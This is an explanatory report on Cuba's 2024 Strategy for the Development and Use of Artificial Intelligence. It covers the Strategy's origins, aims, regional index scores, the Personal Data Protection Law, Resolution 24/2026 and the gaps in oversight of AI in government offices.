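# Cuba's 2024 Strategy for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence

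## What is the Strategy, and how did it come about?

The Strategy for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (*Estrategia para el Desarrollo y Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, hereafter the Strategy) is Cuba's national plan for AI. The government approved it in 2024, most likely in May, and chose the Ministry of Communications (MINCOM) to lead it. MINCOM licenses software businesses and runs the state's digital technology programme.

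The Strategy was approved alongside two broader documents. The Digital Transformation Policy sets the direction for digital technology across government, the economy and social life, and the Digital Agenda is the programme for carrying out that Policy to 2030. All three are in a single PDF that accompanies *Transformación Digital. Política y Agenda 2030*, a short page on the Ministerio de Comunicaciones' website.

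*Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Cuba* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarises the Strategy in English. A national contact point supplied the entry in April 2026 and an OECD analyst edited it a day later, so it is better evidence of how officials describe the Strategy than of how the Strategy works in practice. According to the summary, the drafters considered AI essential to digital transformation and grouped their measures under six axes, from ethics and law to public communication. The OECD records no evaluation of the Strategy.

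### Policy, agenda, strategy and law

In Cuban usage, a policy is a direction that the Communist Party and the government agree on. The policies on digital technology come from guidelines that the Party adopted at its 2011 congress. Guideline 108 called for the gradual computerisation of society, as far as the economy allowed, with a cybersecurity system to protect "technological sovereignty", the government's term for national control over the technology, data and infrastructure the country depends on. In 2016 the Party's development plan to 2030 made telecommunications and information technology a strategic sector. *Las cooperativas cubanas ante la transformación digital* (Rodríguez Musa and Hernández Aguilar, 2025) traces this history and treats the policy documents as political directives, distinct from the legal rules that put them into effect.

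The Agenda turns the Policy into a programme of work. In May 2022, when both documents were still drafts, the minister of communications, Mayra Arevich Marín, said that the Policy would update a 2017 policy on computerisation without replacing it and that the Agenda would be the roadmap, the Ministerio de Comunicaciones reported. The Strategy plays a similar role for AI alone, within the framework of the Policy.

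A strategy imposes no duties on companies or citizens until somebody writes them into a legal norm. Legal norms appear in the official gazette, the Gaceta Oficial, and have ranks, including decree-law, decree, agreement of the Council of Ministers (Cuba's cabinet) and ministerial resolution. Article 8 of Decree-Law 370, which the Ministerio de Comunicaciones (MINCOM) publishes on its site, makes the ministry the body that licenses people and firms to design, install, maintain and sell software. An agreement of the Council of Ministers can be just as binding. Under the Gaceta Oficial's *Acuerdo 10216/2025* (2026), Cubans who sell goods online for payment from abroad must enter their business in the commercial register and open their operations to the tax authorities.

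In Cuba, legal rules can come years after the policy they put into effect. The government had pursued computerisation since 2005 but did not give the policy its first higher-ranking legal rules until 2019, according to Guerrillero's *Cuba adopta normas para avanzar en informatización de la sociedad*. These were a decree-law, two decrees and a Council of Ministers agreement, with six lower-ranking MINCOM resolutions. Rules for AI in state offices took about two and a half years. MINCOM issued them as Resolution 24/2026, which Silva Santos (2026) reported in November 2026 in *Cuba Sets Rules for AI in Government Offices*.

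Official language blurs the distinction. The Government of Cuba's *Contribution by Cuba to the CSTD 2024-2025 priority theme* (2024), a submission to a United Nations panel, calls the Policy, the Agenda and the Strategy "normativa", a word for a body of rules. *Cuba publica la metodología para la transformación digital* (2026), an article on the state news site Cubadebate, calls a ministerial resolution "la ley", the law.

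### How the Strategy took shape

The Strategy grew out of two efforts, one among academics and one in government. Rafael Bello Pérez, a professor at the Central University of Las Villas, described the academic effort in a lecture reported by the Ministerio de Comunicaciones. He said it began at the Ministry of Higher Education during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people there started to examine the need for AI systems. A project to write a national strategy followed, and the resulting strategy eventually became part of the Digital Transformation Policy.

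The government's effort started in the National Innovation Council, which the state created in 2021 to advise the president. In December of that year, the Council spent almost four hours discussing digital transformation. Ailyn Febles Estrada, who heads the Union of Computer Scientists of Cuba, described digital transformation as a stage beyond the computerisation the country had been pursuing. President Miguel Díaz-Canel, who also leads the Communist Party, asked for a policy, saying that without one there would be no priorities. According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones, he wanted the policy's concepts to be based on Cuban socialism and a Marxist view of society, and he warned that the process would stall if it did not reach the municipalities.

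Vice-minister Grisel Reyes described the next steps in an interview that the Ministerio de Comunicaciones republished. The December meeting led to a decision to speed up the work and to prepare a Policy and then an Agenda. In early 2022 the ministry formed a team from several fields, which settled on 17 principles and eight strategic axes. These axes belong to the Policy and the Agenda, and are separate from the Strategy's six. Another group, from universities and from state and private companies, was assessing Cuba's AI capabilities to decide where research should concentrate. Reyes also promised consultation with economic and social sectors, and hoped for a tool that would let the general public take part.

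By May 2022, the Council had preliminary versions of the Policy and the Agenda. At Díaz-Canel's proposal, it sent both to the Party and the government for approval. The ministry's report of that session mentions no AI strategy.

At a meeting with Díaz-Canel at the Palace of the Revolution in Havana, members of the Cuban Academy of Sciences complained that Cuba had no national strategy for AI. The published accounts say only that the meeting was on a Monday, but the complaint means it must have taken place before the Strategy was approved in 2024. Bello and Yailé Caballero Mota of the University of Camagüey opened the discussion. According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones, they said that people in Cuba had been talking about AI since the late 1980s, but that the country's stable community of researchers had produced few products or services. They added that universities and industry had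 little to do with each other. Cuban institutions could train specialists to a high level, but the specialists found few jobs that used their skills. Managers who already ran their processes with digital systems did not fully see that the same systems could inform decisions.

Caballero thought Cuba already had AI work to build on. In Radio Rebelde's *Cuba towards a strategy for the development of artificial intelligence*, she lists work on electricity distribution circuits, biometric identification at the border and predicting walking in patients with ataxia, a movement disorder. But several experts at the meeting said one of the main limitations was the lack of a legal instrument for using data openly and across systems. The chemist Luis Montero Cabrera argued that mass use of AI would need a stable, processable database covering the whole country.

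Díaz-Canel gave instructions to begin work on a strategy at once and to include jurists and specialists in ethics, economics and Marxism. He said the strategy should come first, followed by a public policy and then legal norms. But the Strategy ended up as one part of a broader digital policy.

Accounts of who wrote the Strategy differ slightly. Arevich has credited academics, researchers, officials and staff from the productive and service sectors, working under her ministry's direction. The OECD entry adds civil society and lists "public consultation" among the ways of involving outsiders. However, its description mentions no consultation open to the public, only an expert group, an advisory council that MINCOM appoints, and various forums and awareness activities. It is therefore uncertain whether the participation Reyes had hoped for took place.

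The scientists' influence is easier to see, because the drafters reached almost the same assessment that Bello and Caballero had given the president. According to the OECD's summary, the drafters acknowledged Cuba's research capacity but found few developers, few domestic AI products and only early links between academia and industry.

The Strategy can be confused with a research project that has almost the same name, the *Estrategia de Desarrollo de Inteligencia Artificial en Cuba* (IADES), which the University of Camagüey leads. The Government of Cuba describes IADES in one place as a project through which researchers share knowledge and in another as a strategy that MINCOM approved. It lists the national Strategy separately, as one of the three documents of 2024.

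### Approval and Agreement 5115

All three documents were approved in 2024. In its submission for a UN panel that met on 21 and 22 October that year, the government said they had been approved in "recent months".

The evidence for the month is thinner. It is a Council of Ministers agreement of 24 May 2024, which Cubadebate numbers 5115 and cites as the basis for MINCOM's position as *ente rector*, or lead body, of digital transformation. The same agreement may have approved the Policy, the Agenda and the Strategy, since its date fits the government's "recent months" and a cabinet adopting a policy would naturally name a ministry to lead it. But Cubadebate cites the agreement only in connection with the ministry's role, and no other public source confirms that it approved the three documents.

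The number is also odd. A compendium of regulations from the Ministerio de Comunicaciones (2025) includes an Agreement 8611 of 2019, and the Council's August 2025 agreement on online sales is number 10216. A May 2024 agreement in the same series should have a number between those two. Either there is a misprint or the Council keeps more than one series. Until the agreement's text is found, May 2024 is only a good estimate of when the Strategy was approved.

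The Strategy got wider attention the following January. *Government affirms it is working to "advance in the incorporation"* (OnCubaNews, 2025), citing the Party newspaper Granma, reports that Arevich presented it to Díaz-Canel on 13 January 2025 at a meeting with experts from several sectors. She said the government meant to bring AI into daily processes gradually and responsibly, with the economy and social welfare as priorities. Díaz-Canel said Cuba should aim to be at the forefront, at least in Latin America and the Caribbean. He admitted that the country lacked the infrastructure but argued that it had enough trained people to go ahead anyway. The government had already approved the Strategy the year before, although someone who first heard of it through this coverage could easily think it was new.

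### The UNESCO assessment

The dates do not support the common account that the Strategy resulted from an assessment by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The mistake is understandable because UNESCO designed the assessment partly to help governments write such strategies.

The background to the Strategy is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It sets out values and principles for AI and lists actions for governments to take. In paragraph 49, UNESCO acknowledged that countries would start from different levels of preparation and committed to developing a method that interested states could use to assess how prepared they were. UNESCO launched this method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), in Prague in December 2022.

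UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) explains the procedure. In each country an independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with support from a national team whose members come from UNESCO, the government, universities, civil society and business. They fill in a long questionnaire. It opens with general questions, such as which ministries govern AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The remaining questions cover five dimensions:

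- legal and regulatory, including AI policy, data protection, procurement and freedom of information;
- social and cultural, including inclusion, public trust, health and the environment;
- scientific and educational, including research output, AI talent and what schools teach;
- economic, including labour markets and investment;
- technological and infrastructural, including connectivity, technical standards and computing capacity.

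Some answers are figures, which the team can often take from public datasets, and others are descriptions. On national strategy, for example, the team has to say whether the country has one, whether outside groups had a say in it, and whether it includes a detailed implementation plan, a budget and provisions for monitoring.

The answers form the basis of a country report, which includes a roadmap that UNESCO's experts and the government draw up together. The report describes the country's position on each dimension and identifies the institutional changes it would need to write or strengthen a national AI strategy. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries, although it allows comparisons on particular topics so that governments can learn from one another.

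UNESCO launched the RAM in Cuba in 2023 at Cibersociedad, a computing congress, according to remarks by Anne Lemaistre, the director of its Havana office, that the Ministerio de Comunicaciones (MINCOM) published. The results came out in early 2025, after the government had approved the Strategy in 2024, at a workshop on AI ethics that UNESCO and MINCOM held in Havana. The workshop was probably in February, since UNESCO (2025) announced it in a notice of 7 February, which an ethics blog reproduced on 10 February. OnCubaNews, reviewing UNESCO's work on the island, places it in March, which must be an error unless the two bodies held a second, very similar workshop within weeks.

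The assessment and the drafting probably overlapped. MINCOM worked with UNESCO on the RAM while also responsible for the Strategy, and early answers to the questionnaire may well have reached the drafters. But Cuban scientists had identified the weaknesses named in the Strategy on their own, and Bello's history of the document, as the ministry reported it, does not mention the RAM.

The RAM can still be useful after a country has adopted an AI policy. In Chile, it produced recommendations for updating the existing policy, as UNESCO explained when it published the Chilean report. No equivalent report for Cuba appears to be public as of December 2026, nor do the detailed findings from the Havana workshop. The closest to a published result is Lemaistre's general judgement that Cuba faces challenges but has political commitment and a promising, emerging AI ecosystem. It is therefore unclear how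 Cuba fared on data protection, computing capacity or the other specific matters in the questionnaire.

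## What does the Strategy aim to do, and what has been done?

The Strategy aims to correct the weaknesses its drafters had found. Cuba had capable AI researchers, but few developers, few products of its own and only early links with industry. According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones, Bello said in his lecture that the country also had not trained enough professionals, although it had experts, and had no clear policy for handling data.

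The lack of a data policy affects everything else. A system that forecasts demand for water or flags a suspicious X-ray learns from past records. Somebody has to keep those records in a consistent form and have permission to share them.

Taxes may help explain the shortage of products. According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones, Alejandro Piad Morffis of the University of Havana told a panel that taxes on creating AI products run as high as 70%. He called this a tax on innovation and said it was cheaper to write conventional software or to import products for resale. The published summaries of the Strategy mention no tax measure.

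According to the OECD's summary, the Strategy's general aim is to promote the development, distribution and safe, responsible use of AI in support of social and economic development. Officials hope for higher productivity, fewer human errors, faster decisions and "a revolution" in medical diagnosis, according to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones.

### The six axes

The Strategy has 29 specific objectives under its six axes, and each axis has flagship projects, provincial laboratories and roadmaps, according to the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, a regional index with a file on each country (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). Neither the index's file on Cuba nor the OECD's summary lists all 29 objectives, and the OECD gives much more detail on ethics than on public communication.

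Under **ethics and the legal framework**, the drafters planned ethical principles, legal and technical norms, and protocols for managing risk. According to the OECD's summary, AI systems should respect fundamental rights, protect personal data, and be safe, transparent, explainable and non-discriminatory. Bello's account adds environmental protection, fair access and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result). At this stage, these were aims for future rules.

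The **human capital** axis covers education, specialised training and professional development. Bello said that AI would enter the curriculum at every level as part of other subjects, and that the country would train more specialists. At a 2025 meeting between Díaz-Canel and MINCOM's Advisory Council, participants suggested changing the computer engineering degree and choosing high-performing students for pilot projects, according to CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel wants to use artificial intelligence to emancipate Cuba*.

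According to the summary, the **applications and services** axis covers promoting AI products, monitoring them once they are in use, and setting standards for data management and interoperability (the ability of different institutions' systems to exchange data). Of the six axes, this one most directly addresses the complaint about data.

The **public administration** axis is meant to make government services more efficient, transparent and responsive. Bello said that the processes themselves had to become truly digital. AI can do little for an office that scans paper forms and then handles them by hand.

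On **science and innovation**, Bello mostly described work still to be done. He said Cuba needed to identify research programmes for strategic sectors where AI could help it achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and technological independence.

The OECD lists social communication as one of the Strategy's axes but gives no separate objectives for it. The most closely related activities in its summary are awareness campaigns and forums for government, business, academia and civil society.

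### Priority sectors, deadlines and money

The two published lists of priority sectors both include agriculture, health, education, tourism and public administration. The OECD's list also includes transport, water supply and industry, while Soto and colleagues add banking and research and development. Together, the lists cover so much of the economy that they give little guidance on which sectors should come first when money is short.

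The Strategy has no fixed period of its own. According to Soto and colleagues, the government ties it to the national development plan to 2030 and treats it as open to periodic revision. They describe the 29 objectives as working like goals, but neither they nor the OECD reports any numerical targets. Resolution 24/2026 was the first to set dates for state offices.

The Strategy also has no central budget. Each institution has to include the necessary investment in its own plans, so progress depends on what each ministry or province can afford. Costa Rica's strategy for 2024–2027 specifies no budget either, although Soto and colleagues credit it with a detailed action plan, 35 expected results and quantitative evaluation.

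### What has been built or used

The best-documented use of AI in Cuba is the automatic issuing of legal certificates at the Ministry of Justice. OnCubaNews reported that, at the January 2025 meeting with Díaz-Canel, experts said the system had handled about 30% of certificate requests since 2023, or more than 2,532,000 certificates, and that the goal was to pass 80%. If the first two figures are right, the ministry received about 8.4 million requests in roughly two years, in a country of about 11 million people.

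No newer share appears to be public as of December 2026. It is also unclear from the accounts of the meeting what AI contributes to issuing a certificate, and some of the work may be fairly simple automation. The service began before the government approved the Strategy, so its launch can't be credited to the Strategy.

There is much less evidence on medicine. Experts at the same meeting listed it among the fields where Cuba was developing AI, but the published accounts include no hospital names, patient numbers or measures of accuracy. The research Caballero has described on walking in ataxia patients is still one of the few specific examples. The experts also reported progress in recognising faces and fingerprints for criminal investigations, again without figures.

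The most prominent commercial product is SocIA, an assistant from Avangenio, a software company that belongs to the state's Business Group of Computing and Communications. CiberCuba's *An artificial intelligence agent developed in Cuba has been presented* describes the launch, probably in 2025. SocIA works with text, audio and video on phones, tablets and computers. Customers can set up agents (programs that carry out tasks) to analyse data, draft emails or automate routine work. Avangenio planned Basic, Team and Enterprise versions.

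Alain Abel Garófalo, Avangenio's head of AI strategy, said the company already used SocIA and had saved money compared with hiring outside services. He also said users preferred it to foreign products in comparative tests. CiberCuba's account does not include test results, customer numbers or the name of the underlying language model, so readers cannot check how good the product is or how much of it is Cuban. Garófalo said the company was also exploring a possible role for SocIA in medical diagnosis.

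The University of Havana developed Cecilia, a Cuban language model, in 2025. Alic.IA, a virtual assistant for Cuban lawyers, appeared the same year, according to Radio Cadena Agramonte's *Despite difficulties, Cuba advanced in digital transformation during 2025* (2026). The review also mentions Soberanía, a new government platform where citizens can prove their identity online and request documents, but does not describe it as an AI system.

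Two organisations are trying to bring researchers and industry closer. One is an Artificial Intelligence Consortium of institutions, companies and universities, which its organisers presented at the 2025 Havana International Fair. The other is Havana's Science and Technology Park. Its president, Rafael Luis Torralbas Ezpeleta, said the park could unite the academic and productive sectors and serve the Digital Transformation Policy, Guerrillero reported. Bello thought that AI was starting to be used outside the laboratory to solve practical problems.

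### How Cuba compares with the region

The Latin American AI Index (ILIA) is an outside measure of these efforts. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean produce the current edition, which scores 19 countries on a scale from 0 to 100.

Cuba first appeared in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) in 2024, scoring 27.96 points against a regional average of 42.08. It scored slightly above average in research, at 43.26 against 41.43, but only about half the average in connectivity and computing. It also scored zero for strategy because the index treated Cuba as having none, although the government had approved one months earlier.

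Some of the other 2024 scores were estimates. The compilers used a statistical method to fill in missing values for all four indicators on data. They did the same for many of the innovation indicators, and acknowledged that this might explain why Cuba did so well in research and development.

The 2025 edition, which Soto and colleagues coordinated, gives the current figures:

| Measure | Cuba | Regional average | Cuba's rank among 19 countries |
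|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall | 28.69 | 42.98 | 15 |
| Connectivity | 26.69 | 61.08 | 19 |
| Computing | 3.40 | 21.31 | 19 |
| Devices | 5.07 | 40.34 | 19 |
| Data | 16.11 | 47.73 | 19 |
| Human talent | 26.51 | 37.32 | 18 |
| Research | 34.18 | 35.80 | 10 |
| Adoption | 23.41 | 50.29 | 19 |
| Governance | 40.09 | 47.57 | 9 |

A more detailed table in the same edition gives the overall score as 28.57, a negligible difference. The compilers changed the index's structure and warn that the new score is not directly comparable with the one for 2024. They recalculated the 2024 total as 24.32, so the apparent gain is more than four points.

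Most of the apparent gain comes from governance, where Cuba's score rose from 10.47 to 40.09 once the compilers counted the Strategy, so part of the rise corrects the previous year's omission. Meanwhile, the score for the conditions AI needs, such as infrastructure, data and skills, fell from 25.03 to 18.94, the lowest in the region.

The research figures support the drafters' diagnosis. Cuba has 19.85 active AI researchers per million people, not far below the regional average of 24.27, and women make up 32% of its AI authors, the highest share in the region. But it has only 16 software developers per million, compared with 70 in Ecuador. It scores zero for advanced AI talent, as it did in 2024, when the index recorded no postgraduate AI programmes.

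Cuba's score for government adoption is 8.45, against an average of 43.07. This seems at odds with the more than 2.5 million automatic certificates. The indicator draws on general measures of digital government and on the use of AI for citizen participation, so it may not reflect a system that works well inside one ministry. Even so, one successful service would not make up for the low level of digital government elsewhere. There is too little information to judge private use, since Soto and colleagues had no Cuban data on active users of AI applications or the time and money they spend on them.

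### Electricity, connections and equipment

Only about 33% of Cuban households have internet access, according to Soto and colleagues, although 71% of people use the internet, presumably many by mobile phone. Few homes have a computer, and smartphones are expensive relative to incomes. Cuba has no certified data centres and few secure internet servers. ETECSA, the state telecommunications company, does have data centres, and the government invited foreign investment in them in June 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Cuba Welcomes Foreign Investment in ETECSA Data Centers and Embraces Artificial Intelligence*).

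Electricity is the more immediate problem. By July 2026, Cuba was in one of its most severe energy crises in decades (Morales, 2026, *Cuba Joins Global AI Cooperation Group Amid Severe Energy Crisis*). In August, officials at Havana's electric company told Díaz-Canel that they were working with AI experts from the University of Havana to distribute power cuts more fairly among the capital's municipalities. They gave no date for putting the programs into use (Castillo, 2026, *Díaz-Canel Vows Fairer Power Outages with Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). Even if the programs work, they would not increase the power supply.

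Many Cubans commenting online are skeptical of the official enthusiasm for AI. In June 2026 Cubadebate posted a video presenting the University of Computer Sciences as the national reference centre for developing AI in academia. Dozens of people replied, "With what electricity?", according to CiberCuba's *Which electricity?* (2026). One wrote that the country had no electricity, internet or cloud services. These comments may not represent wider public opinion, but they are consistent with the index's findings on connectivity and computing. The state also still handled its regulated sales of liquefied gas manually, despite promises to automate them, according to CiberCuba's report on SocIA.

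The independent news outlet 14ymedio raised the argument again after MINCOM published Resolution 24/2026 in November. *Entre apagones y oficinas sin recursos* (2026) questioned whether ministries and local governments could run advanced digital systems amid long blackouts, poor connections and deteriorating computer equipment. It also pointed out that the resolution requires each institution to prepare investment plans and budgets but provides no specific funding and identifies no source for it. The 2024 Strategy also lacked specific funding and did not identify a source.

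Ailyn Febles Estrada, by then a vice-minister of communications, presented the resolution to the press. According to Jouli (2026), in *Cuba*, she said that its purpose went beyond adding software to existing routines and involved "a process of organisational and cultural change". Silva Santos reported that Febles Estrada answered the objection about blackouts by saying that some steps need no electricity.

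Some of the early work can continue during a power cut, such as dropping a redundant form, deciding who is responsible for each procedure or listing the records an office holds. But an office cannot run a virtual assistant during a power cut, and citizens without power or a connection cannot use one.

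## Who governs AI under the Strategy, and what binds them?

As the lead body for digital transformation, MINCOM holds most of the formal power over AI in Cuba. The Strategy sets out its main responsibilities, according to a summary in Guerrillero's *Cuba y los Brics una alianza que inicia con inteligencia artificial*. The OECD entry lists these as coordinating the work of other ministries, supervising it across sectors, managing the risks of misuse, and evaluating the economic and social effects.

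The minister can issue binding rules by resolution. MINCOM did so in 2022, with a regulation on the security of personal data in electronic form, and again in November 2026, with Resolution 24/2026. Two weeks before that resolution, the Gaceta Oficial published Law 186, which sets general terms for the structure and operation of government bodies (Arzuaga Junco, 2026, *Publican en Cuba Ley de Organización de la Administración del Estado*). MINCOM's authority over AI predates this law and comes from the cabinet.

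### The Advisory Council and the other ministries

MINCOM appoints the Advisory Council, which helps the ministry carry out the Strategy. The council's members include state bodies and institutions, whose experts took part in an AI event in Varadero (Ministerio de Comunicaciones, 2025). No full list of members appears to be public.

As far as is publicly known, the Council only gives advice. At the Varadero event, participants discussed the need for a livelier market in AI products and closer contact between industry and universities. CiberCuba reported that when the Council met Díaz-Canel, its recommendations were about degree courses and promising students. The Council has no publicly reported power to approve or stop a system, or to demand a ministry's records. Because MINCOM picks its members, it is also poorly placed to act as a check on MINCOM. But it can advise the president directly,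 which may matter more in Cuba than formal power would.

Most of the practical duties fall on the other ministries and on provincial and municipal governments. According to Jouli, each has to draw up its own strategy for digital transformation and AI, using the method in Resolution 24/2026 as a guide. The head of each institution has to chair the group that directs the work, so a minister cannot leave it entirely to the computing department.

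MINCOM reports on the Strategy once a year, as part of the evaluation of the Digital Transformation Policy and the Agenda. The OECD entry does not name the body that receives the report. As of April 2026 it also recorded no evaluation, although the Strategy was almost two years old and at least one annual review should have taken place. Officials may have reviewed the Policy as a whole and barely touched on AI, or they may not count an internal report as an evaluation. Either way, the public has no official assessment of the Strategy's progress.

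### The Personal Data Protection Law

Citizens' strongest protection comes from Law 149/2022, which predates the Strategy. The National Assembly passed it in May 2022, and it took effect in February 2023. *Ley 149/2022 De Protección de Datos Personales* (Gaceta Oficial, 2022) does not mention AI, but it covers all processing of personal data by public and private bodies, whether on paper or by computer.

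Under the law, people can see the data that an institution holds on them, learn the general terms on which it processes them, and have wrong or outdated entries corrected. They can also ask for deletion when the data have served their purpose or when the institution mishandles them. Article 23, which comes closest to addressing AI, allows a person to object to processing, automated or not, used to assess personal traits or predict such things as work performance, financial situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The objection succeeds only if the processing significantly harms the person's rights and interests.

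An institution has five working days to accept or reject a request. If it accepts, it has to act within ten working days of receiving the request. It can extend each period once, by the same length.

Two other provisions affect how ministries could build AI systems. An institution may collect only the data it strictly needs and use them only for the purpose it announced. Taken literally, this would stop a ministry from training a model on files it had gathered for another purpose, unless the people in those files agreed or the ministry first anonymised the files. But Article 63 lets institutions share personal data with one another inside Cuba for reasons of general welfare, public order, defence or national security, and for other sufficiently serious reasons. These grounds are broad enough to cover most of the data sharing an AI project would need.

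Article 17 allows institutions to process data without consent on the same grounds of welfare, order and security, and Article 28 allows them to refuse access, correction or an objection on those grounds. Article 28 also allows refusal for other reasons that "significantly" justify it. The institution must explain its refusal in a reasoned decision, so the citizen has stated reasons to challenge.

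The armed forces and the Ministry of the Interior have even more discretion. Their ministers apply the law according to the characteristics of their institutions and can adapt the rules. The police belong to the Interior Ministry, so face and fingerprint recognition in criminal investigations probably falls under the most flexible part of the law.

The Ministry of Justice oversees data protection compliance, and its minister is responsible for a national register of databases. Cuba did not set up a separate data protection authority. Each state body authorises officials to impose penalties within its own field. The penalties are a warning, a fine of up to 20,000 pesos, suspension of the database for up to five days, or its closure. A fine on a ministry would mostly move money within the state. Closure is much more serious, but officials may hesitate to close a database that a public service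 depends on.

### What Resolution 24/2026 requires

Arevich signed Resolution 24/2026, which appeared in the Gaceta Oficial on 17 November 2026 and took effect on 24 November. 14ymedio reported that it applies to the central ministries and to provincial and municipal administrations. This apparently leaves out companies that sell AI products to the public. The main rules for those companies are still Law 149/2022 and MINCOM's software licences.

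The method combines redesigning administrative processes, planning computer systems and gradually introducing AI, according to Cubadebate. Each institution first assesses its technology, staff and databases. The group under the institution's head then directs the work, and specialised teams carry out the projects.

The governing principle is "data first, AI later". Before an institution introduces AI, it must check whether its systems can exchange data with other institutions' systems and consider using the Ficha Única del Ciudadano, a single record for each citizen. This is the part of the resolution that best fits the scientists' diagnosis. If two offices spell a person's name differently or record her address in different years, a system that combines their files may treat her as two people or confuse her with somebody else.

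The timetable has three stages:

- In 2026 and 2027, institutions create the necessary conditions, organise their data and train officials.
- In 2028, they run pilot systems.
- In 2029 and 2030, they extend AI to more administrative processes.

The planned uses start with virtual assistants that answer questions and help with paperwork, predictive systems that support decisions, and automatic anomaly detection. More advanced tools would write reports, coordinate work between institutions and carry out tasks without continuous supervision.

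Citizens have a right to know when and how an institution uses AI in decisions that affect them. Institutions must also keep human supervision over critical decisions. AI tools can still handle other decisions unsupervised, so someone has to decide which ones are critical. The published accounts of the resolution do not define "critical" or say who decides. A ministry might class the refusal of a small benefit as routine, while the family that applied for it might consider it critical. It is also unclear how closely officials must supervise these decisions. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, with no time to open the files, would add little protection.

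Institutions must also identify jobs that digital transformation may make obsolete and develop retraining for the people who hold them. 14ymedio noted that the resolution includes no estimate of how many jobs could be lost and sets aside no money for the retraining. An institution could therefore formally comply by listing the jobs and outlining a course.

### Which ethical principles can citizens enforce?

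The Ministerio de Comunicaciones reported that members of the Academy of Sciences stressed to Díaz-Canel at a meeting that ethics should be part of everything designed. The Strategy's principles needed later rules to make them binding, and so far those rules cover some principles more fully than others.

| Principle | Closest binding rule | Can a citizen enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Law 149/2022 | Yes, with broad exemptions |
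| Transparency | Right to know about AI use, in Resolution 24/2026 | In part; no procedure for asking |
| Non-discrimination | Consent for sensitive data and the right to object, in Law 149/2022 | In part; only through the use of personal data |
| Explainability | No specific rule on explaining AI decisions | No |
| Traceability | Systems must be open to audit by the state, under Resolution 24/2026 | No; the power belongs to the state |
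| Safety | Human supervision of critical decisions, under Resolution 24/2026 | No specific procedure |

Non-discrimination is harder to secure than the table suggests. Under Law 149/2022, skin colour, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability and political affiliation are all sensitive data, and an institution normally needs a person's express consent to process them. But a system can discriminate without using any of these data. If it learns from past decisions in which officials rejected many applicants from one neighbourhood, it may keep giving lower scores to people who live there. Most of them may share a skin colour, even if the data doesn't record it. Detecting this would require comparing refusal rates between groups, and neither the OECD's summary nor 14ymedio's account mentions a duty to do so.

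MINCOM's 2022 regulation requires holders of electronic records to keep them confidential and intact and to report cybersecurity incidents. These duties protect records from intruders but don't help a citizen whose application an AI system has misjudged.

### An example: a refused benefit

Suppose that in 2028 a ministry tests a system that predicts which households most need financial help. A woman applies at one of the ministry's local offices. The system gives her a low priority, and an official refuses her application on that basis.

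If an office uses AI to assess a woman's household and the system ranks her low, Resolution 24/2026 gives her the right to know that the office used AI and how. According to 14ymedio, the resolution has no specific procedure for requesting an explanation, so she may have to rely on the office to tell her. If it doesn't, she can use Law 149/2022 to request the data it holds on her and general information about how it processes them. This might reveal that a system assessed her household, but not necessarily why it ranked her low.

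If she finds that her file wrongly includes the wages of a son who moved out two years ago, she can demand a correction. She has to supply evidence, because Article 24 presumes that recorded data are true. She can also object to the assessment itself under Article 23, on the ground that it predicts her financial situation and significantly harms her interests.

If the office rejects her requests, she has ten working days to file a complaint. Because the office belongs to a ministry, the complaint goes first to the superior of the people in charge of the database. A complaint against a private company would go straight to court. The superior must hold a hearing within ten working days and rule within five more. Including the five days the office had to answer her originally, she could wait about 30 working days, or six weeks, for a ruling. Extensions could bring that to eight weeks. The superior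 can order temporary measures in the meantime. If she loses, she can go to court.

These deadlines are short, and on paper the procedure is a real safeguard. A successful complaint would correct her file or end the processing she objected to, but it would not in itself get her the benefit. Law 149/2022 does not oblige the office to reopen its decision, so she would have to challenge the refusal through whatever appeal the benefit's rules allow. She can also claim compensation if mishandled data caused her a loss.

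Her position is much weaker if every entry in the file is correct but the system weighed them badly, because she then has nothing to correct. To object under Article 23, she would have to show that the assessment harmed her, without any clear right to see how the system reached it.

### The criticism and the government's case

14ymedio criticized the resolution for creating no independent supervisor, including no procedure for contesting automated decisions, not requiring anyone to publish audit results, and setting no specific penalties.

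The criticism about supervision is sound, because MINCOM wrote the resolution, leads the programme and checks compliance through its own General Directorate of Informatics, as Cubadebate's account of the final provisions confirms. The Ministry of Justice, which belongs to the same government, provides some outside oversight, but only over personal data. The courts can become involved only after a citizen complains, which she is unlikely to do if she does not know that a system assessed her.

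14ymedio is right that the resolution leaves a gap on appeals, but Law 149/2022 fills part of it, as the example shows. The law covers faulty data better than faulty reasoning by a system. It also sets some penalties, but none for an institution that hides its use of AI or leaves a critical decision to a machine. Superiors could presumably discipline the officials responsible if they chose to.

The lack of a duty to publish audits may matter most. Institutions will have to conduct audits and periodic evaluations, so the information should exist. If MINCOM published it, journalists and researchers could do some of the work of an independent supervisor without the state having to create a new body. MINCOM has so far published no evaluation of the Strategy itself, which is discouraging.

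The resolution understandably does not set up a regulator or a new kind of appeal, since it is a working method for offices and a ministerial resolution has a low legal rank. Those would normally be created by a law. But Cuba has no such law on AI, and the resolution allows pilots to begin in 2028 whether or not the National Assembly passes one.

Febles Estrada has argued for a common method, saying that ministries, provinces and municipalities needed a guide to change how they work, manage resources better and respond more efficiently to the public. The state of Cuban data supports her argument. If every ministry chose its own formats and suppliers, Cuba would end up with a new set of systems that could not exchange records. A single lead ministry can impose one standard. Cuba also has few software developers, and a separate regulator would compete for them with the offices it oversaw.

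These are good reasons for one ministry to coordinate the work, but weaker reasons for it to judge the work as well. The Ministry of Justice already oversees the data law, and a small unit there could review the most sensitive systems without many specialists.

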